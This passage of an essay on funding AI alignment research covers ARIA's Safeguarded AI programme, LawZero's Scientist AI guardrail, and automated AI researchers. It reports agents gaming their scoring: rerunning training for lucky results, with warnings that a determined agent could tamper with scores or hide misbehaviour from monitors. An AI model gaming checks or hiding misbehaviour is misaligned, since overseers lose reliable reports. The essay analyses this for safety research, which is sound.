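2. They write a safety specification. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
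3. AI systems train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that it meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.
4. A verifier, a program simple enough for people to prove correct, checks the proof. The operator deploys the controller only if the proof passes.

A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it, but people do have to trust the world model and the specification. If the model leaves out one way the grid can fail, the grid may still fail that way even with a valid proof. Dalrymple therefore also wanted software that compares incoming data with the world model while the controller is running.

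Some parts of this plan were much closer to ready than others. Proof checkers already existed, and an earlier DARPA programme had put formally verified software on a crewed helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks. But nobody had a single mathematical language that could describe power grids, epidemics and neural networks together, so that part was still theory.

Dalrymple divided the work into technical areas, each aimed at a claim that sceptics make. A demonstration in the first area, the languages and software for storing models and checking proofs, would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. One in the second, machine learning, would answer the claim that a provably safe system could not compete economically, and one in the third, applications, would answer the claim that nobody would use such a system. These demonstrations are good Heilmeier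 exams because each would count against a specific objection.

Each area also had small first steps. Theorists would get one or two projects each and could change direction every quarter or even every month. ARIA would judge them largely by how much they used one another's results. One or two software companies would first work out what the theorists needed, and ARIA would make a much larger award to build it only if that succeeded. Application teams would begin by studying users' needs. Dalrymple wanted each application to have an existing method to compare against and versions of the problem ranging from trivial to far beyond current methods. Such a range shows where a technique stops working, as ARC's collection of tiny models does.

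### Cancelling the largest award

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning area £18 million, almost a third of the budget, in a single grant to a non-profit organisation. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It asked them for a technical roadmap and a plan for the organisation that would host the work (ARIA, 2025). Applications for the £18 million grant were due on 1 October 2025, and teams without the earlier funding could also apply.

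ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, so ARIA would probably choose nobody. He still hadn't thought of calling off the selection until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

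In 2026, ARIA also dropped its second call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director that year, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The table compares the 2024 plan with the programme in late 2026.

| Part of the 2024 plan | Kind of work | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages for world models, specifications and proofs | Theory | 22 projects, of which 15 are active |
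| Software for storing models, checking proofs and involving people | Engineering | Broader aims and more money |
| AI that builds models, finds proofs and trains controllers | Machine-learning research | Cancelled |
| Use in power grids, supply chains and similar systems | Study of users' needs, then engineering | First projects continue to their planned end; eight cybersecurity projects replace the second phase |

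ARIA said it moved the £18 million to the software tools because of the speed of AI progress. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a different reason for changing the applications, which is that this progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. The original applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI, and that matters less if anyone can get such AI without the safeguards.

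The programme's theory of how it would reduce risk had also weakened. In 2024 Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers. In his simplified model, such an agreement could hold if the work took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. By May 2026, in the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considered a timely international consensus less likely and turned to making society more resilient.

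The plan changed because of what other people built and what governments seemed unlikely to do, neither of which a scale of technical readiness measures. No experiment showed that a gatekeeper could or couldn't work. Heilmeier's question "who cares?" comes closer to covering these reasons, if a funder keeps asking it after the programme has started.

The case for cancelling the grant is strong for proof search, since general progress in mathematics and programming helps directly with finding proofs. It is weaker for world models, because a model can be excellent at proofs and still lack information about how a particular supply chain fails. One funded team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before building its models. HASH writes in *Safeguarded AI* that it still considers AI that builds world models important and is continuing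 to invest in it.

Staging saved ARIA from committing £18 million to work it no longer wanted, and cost it a few months' funding for the first teams. The applicants also spent effort on detailed plans for an organisation that nobody will fund. The episode also shows that a stage boundary doesn't stop a programme by itself. Dalrymple already expected to select nobody, but it still took a colleague's question to make stopping a real option. In its current cybersecurity call, ARIA explicitly reserves the right to make no awards in a given round.

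ARIA relies on fixed terms for the same purpose. Directors usually serve three years and can stay for two more. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that this limit forces them to cut projects that aren't working. A successor may also find it easier to drop a founder's favourite idea, although in this case the founder made the largest cut himself.

### What the programme now tests

The cybersecurity teams build software components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system. This gives ARIA interim test results each cycle that are hard to dispute.

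However, Safeguarded AI is now being tested on a more mature subject than its original one. Formally verified software had already withstood attacks in DARPA's programme, and the new work tests whether AI can make it practical on a much larger scale. That is worth finding out, especially while AI is making cyberattacks easier. But a secure firewall would provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a world model accurate enough to make a proof about a power grid trustworthy. Ammann hopes to reach such systems later, but Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, so its most original claim may not be fully tested.

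Ammann also says that even with proof checking, how much AI agents can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. As AI takes over the proofs, people have to put more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, which they must still check themselves.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trustworthy "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for research, as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems, or to help build more capable AI safely.

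The 2025 paper contains no equations, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the idea into a formal safety case. If a web page says that the earth is flat, the training data record only that its author wrote this. Measurements, program outputs and proofs can enter as facts. The predictor must also estimate the probability that the earth is flat, as one possible explanation of why people wrote what they did. Users then ask whether the earth is flat, rather than what people say about it. This labelling is an attempt to get ARC's direct translator instead of its human simulator.

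The second element is a training rule under which developers score the predictor only on a fixed dataset, never on what happens after someone acts on its predictions. The predictor would therefore get no reward for influencing people, unlike a chatbot rewarded for users' approval, which can learn to influence its users.

Before releasing each answer, a guardrail compares the predictor's estimates of the odds of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. Suppose the chance of harm is 3 in 10,000 if the answer is released and 1 in 10,000 if it is withheld. Releasing the answer triples the odds, which raises their natural logarithm by about 1.1. If the developers limit the increase to 0.7, roughly a doubling of the odds, the guardrail withholds the answer.

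The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R describes predictors before training, when their parameters are random. If these predictors are grouped by score, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

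The theorem follows in a few lines from the assumption that C exists, so the safety case depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C should be modest because training never rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. R would be especially hard to estimate by sampling, because the groups that matter most are those that predict well, and a network with random parameters almost never does.

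Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They specify what relabelling the data must achieve but have no complete algorithm for doing it. They say their approach only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a predictor might hold beliefs that are never expressed as statements in language. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

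The objection most relevant to readiness is that the predictor might learn that "X is true" means roughly "people would say X". This could happen because, outside mathematics and science, almost all the relabelled data records what somebody said. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to prefer real facts, because one fact can explain what many sources say, but they call this an assumption that needs testing.

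Researchers could run a toy test now by writing a set of documents whose authors share a mistaken belief, adding a few measurements that contradict it, and training a small predictor on both. If the predictor reported the belief as fact, the relabelling would have failed at its main purpose. Success would be limited evidence, because the researchers would know the truth, while a future system might face questions whose answers nobody knows. But the test would cost far less than a frontier model.

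### LawZero's money and its next stage

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It began with 15 staff and about US$30 million. The donors included Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that the money would fund about 18 months of work. By August 2025, after a Gates Foundation grant, the total had passed US$35 million, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (2025).

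LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, found that LawZero had not settled on what product it would eventually make and was seeking federal money for growth and computing. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Its main public result so far is the safety case, alongside other research papers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

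LawZero more than doubled its staff when its central idea had been stated precisely but not yet tested on a toy problem. This is defensible if the new staff are building the missing pieces, since nobody can test the relabelling until someone writes an algorithm for it. A staff of 100 would be harder to defend if no small predictor had yet been shown to separate facts from common opinion.

Bengio also has a staged plan. He told The Guardian that LawZero would first demonstrate the method, starting from open-source models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. In an interview quoted by TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he said the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. The second stage would therefore cost far more than the first, and no funder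 has publicly committed to it.

LawZero's donors can protect themselves by declining to give more, which limits their loss to roughly the first US$35 million. But they can't be as selective as ARIA, which could cancel one part of its programme and keep the rest, because they support a whole organisation built around one idea. They would be better protected if LawZero published the result it expects from its first demonstration and the simple baseline the demonstration has to beat, such as a standard language model prompted to estimate the same risks.

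### Many small grants

AISI's Alignment Project spread its £27 million over 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. ARIA's cancelled grant would have paid for 40 projects of that size. If AISI misjudges an average project, it risks less than 2% of the budget, and paying in arrears can reduce the loss further.

The project's criteria allow theory without experimental results, provided that the problem is well defined. They select for ideas that have reached about readiness level 2.

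Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also spread its money widely and set a high bar for conceptual work and moonshots. Open Philanthropy was one of the donors that launched LawZero, whose Scientist AI proposal was a conceptual moonshot. The proposal may have met that bar, and Bengio's record probably made funding it look less risky. A less famous researcher with an equally undeveloped idea would have found it much harder to raise US$30 million.

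Small grants protect a funder well against bad luck with individual projects, but less well against flaws in its own judgement. If the same reviewers apply the same criteria to 60 grants, a mistake in the criteria affects all of them. Small grants also suit work that splits into independent pieces. EleutherAI could test anomaly detectors within a modest grant and drop them when they proved unreliable. But a gatekeeper needs a modelling language, a proof checker and a controller that work together, so somebody has to coordinate their development.

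The Alignment Project's other weakness is that it offers successful teams no set path to a larger award. ARIA tied its small software contracts to a larger award from the start, so a team that did well knew where its next money could come from. A funder with £27 million could instead award 40 grants of £450,000 and keep the remaining £9 million for three follow-up grants of £3 million each, paid only to projects that pass a test agreed at the start. This would fund 20 fewer first attempts, so the funder should do it only if it expects at least a few projects to need more money than another small grant could provide.

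## AI agents as experimenters: how the cost of testing ideas has changed

A small first grant mostly pays for people to write code, run experiments and find out what went wrong. AI agents now do much of this work. Claude wrote all the code for one of the stronger entries in ARC's estimation contest, and Anthropic has used the model to run whole series of alignment experiments, from reading the literature to training the models.

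### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the most developed of these systems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). It runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and works on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, such as deception, flattery or compliance with jailbreaks. The models it tries to fix are small open ones with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A run goes as follows:

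1. Four agents search the literature and write up each relevant method as a recipe.
2. Five research agents start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, chooses a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any result.
3. A monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or imitate a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores it.
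5. The agent posts the result for the others to read and begins again. This continues for up to 48 hours.

Each kind of misbehaviour has three to five benchmarks. The system measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closes on each benchmark, then takes the geometric mean across them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't generalise.

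The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all the automated audits, in which another Claude model generates new scenarios to provoke it.

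An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so five agents running for 48 hours cost less than $1,000. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. The $1,000 excludes the GPUs, the monitors and the people who chose and checked the benchmarks, but that is still very cheap for about 150 attempts at a problem.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers who had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on them. Their ideas covered seven kinds of misbehaviour, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents could keep the luckiest of many attempts. Some of the published figures also make the difference look larger than it was. On deception, Anthropic reports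 that its agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When attempts cost this little and the score is reliable, the starting point seems to matter less.

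### What good benchmark scores leave open

Anthropic's summary is too strong in saying that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. The system rejected a method only if a capability score fell by more than the test's margin of error, which was roughly 11 to 13 points for IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The winning methods lowered the IFEval score in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain all ten. A developer would want a larger test before using any of these methods in a product.

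The benchmarks are also proxies for how a model behaves in use. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which they would have to do in a commercial model. The agents can't work on misbehaviour that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

An earlier experiment shows that a good benchmark result may not carry over to a product. Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in another five, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment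 task*, the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

Chen and colleagues got a better result on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on only about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

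Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by retraining the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The team warns that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Anthropic's agents both chose the experiments and wrote the code, so their success doesn't show how good their choices were. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills, using eight open-ended research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. This repeats until the model has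 used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task. They used the same coding agent but had no AI help designing experiments or interpreting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best attempt on each task as the human baseline.

One measure of research taste is how much computation a researcher needs to reach a given score. If an expert takes 40 GPU hours and a model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computation, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

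*TasteVal* measures how well a researcher designs experiments on a given problem and learns from them, which *TastyBench*, another project on measuring research taste, calls tactical taste. *TasteVal* does not measure how well the researcher chooses the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this and say the omitted skills might improve more slowly. Someone deciding whether to fund an early idea mainly needs skill at choosing problems, and models' results there are less impressive. In Baig and colleagues' comparison of safety proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers much less often than those researchers were estimated to agree with one another.

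The tasks also come with a score, which an early alignment idea usually lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so models had to build their own measures of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of this effect, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known how they would be scored. But the drop suggests that results on well-measured problems overstate how useful these agents would be on a vague one.

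Another weakness in the transcripts is that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Someone who hands a toy test to an agent should therefore explicitly ask for repeated runs and controls.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI judge check 540 of the models' final submissions for components that were new to the literature. It found none. The human submissions had none either, so this may mean only that the tasks didn't require invention.

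### Conjectures as tests

Some alignment ideas need a proof more than an experiment, and AI has made proofs much faster to find. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, work that Quanta Magazine calls innovative. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July. If a team can state an alignment idea as a conjecture, an agent might refute it before anyone pays to build on it.

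The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers a conjecture of this kind in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The mathematician Timothy Gowers informally proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Christiano's first bet, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is a version of this idea. ARC wanted to state it formally so that people could at least ask whether it is true.

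ARC's version concerns circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. When n = 10, about a million of these strings end in ten zeros. A random scrambling would turn roughly a thousand of them into strings that also end in ten zeros, so a circuit that produces no such strings from them looks like an extreme coincidence. ARC conjectures that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check. The same program must reject all explanations for nearly all random circuits, which rules out a program that accepts anything.

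The conjecture is precise enough for an AI to work on, but there is no public sign that one has proved or refuted it. A refutation may be very hard to find, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous unproven claim in computer science. If P equalled NP, a fast program could check for the coincidence directly, and the conjecture would be true. So a formal statement isn't always quick to test. A proof would support Christiano's first bet but leave open how hard explanations are to find, which he considers the riskier question.

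ARC's researchers use AI on smaller conjectures. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a New York Times profile, describes how Winer asked ChatGPT about a conjecture he couldn't prove on simplified networks. ChatGPT took 77 seconds to write a two-page formal statement. Winer then asked for a proof or a refutation, without tricks that avoided the spirit of the problem. ChatGPT called the conjecture plausible and produced several pages of unfinished analysis. Winer told it to try harder, and it worked for more than two hours while he supervised eight other AI agents.

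His warning about tricks matters because a formal statement can fail to capture the idea behind it. A counterexample may then refute only the wording, and someone has to judge whether it also refutes the idea. An answer without an explanation gives little help with that judgment. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune in July 2026 that people can check the counterexample but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Without such an explanation, a team can drop a conjecture but would have trouble repairing it.

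Most theoretical ideas in alignment aren't ready for this kind of test. The matching sampling principle and mechanistic anomaly detection, for example, still lack a key definition. Faster proofs will help only after someone has written down the claims to prove.

### Cheap experiments and scarce attention

When an idea costs little enough to build, trying it immediately is better than running even a good pilot first, so there is less reason to deliberate for long. A funder might reasonably conclude that most proposals should go straight to an AI agent.

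Experiments have become cheap mainly for ideas that can be scored with an existing metric. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because public benchmarks existed, and named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as an example of work that is much harder to supervise. They also required each benchmark to leave room for improvement and to have at least 25 usable test items. If funders compare projects by results per dollar, problems like ELK will rank poorly regardless of how much they matter.

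Agents can also concentrate on one approach to a problem. For flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. When Chen and colleagues made two agents propose more novel methods, the winning method did much better in the audit on power-seeking but worse on flattery. Novelty can therefore help, but agents may need instructions to seek it.

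Christiano argues for working out ideas in advance on the assumption that, if current alignment methods fail, AI may still be poor at conceptual work and people may have little attention to spare. In *Returning to ARC*, he adds that even good work by AI may not help if it is in an unfamiliar field and people can't understand it quickly enough to trust it. Just reading the work can take a long time. The agents in Anthropic's experiment wrote 1,601 short papers, which would take one person about 400 hours to read at 15 minutes each.

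Christiano also doubts that waiting for current methods to fail would teach researchers much about how to replace them. He thinks a model that hacks a company to earn reward and one that tries to take over a government could differ mainly in capability. He cites an essay he wrote in 2016, which he believes describes the AI of 2026 well, as evidence that people can prepare early.

The best reply is that researchers learn more from failures than from predicting them, and that better AI will help them respond. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work, thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn each time. Past predictions also give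 some reason to doubt new ones. In the 2010s many researchers worried about how to teach human values to systems that learned by trial and error, but language models then gained a good understanding of those values from human writing. Work designed for the earlier kind of system could easily have been wasted.

AI may also get better at conceptual work sooner than Christiano fears. The unit distance counterexample used ideas from a distant field, so at least in mathematics, AI already does more than tune known methods.

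This reply is persuasive about failures that developers can see and survive, but weaker for a model that hides its misbehaviour, since penalising what developers catch may train the model to hide the rest. Success in mathematics is also limited evidence about alignment concepts, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a definition of deception is right.

Christiano now says that his 2016 essay overemphasized new methods, and that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work. He wants only a bit of effort to go into fundamentally new approaches. A supporter of learning from failures could accept that, especially if the effort goes into work that agents can't yet do. For instance, a month of human work on a better test for ELK might let agents try more than a hundred reporters in two days. Without such a test, they would probably spend those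 days improving a score on an existing benchmark.
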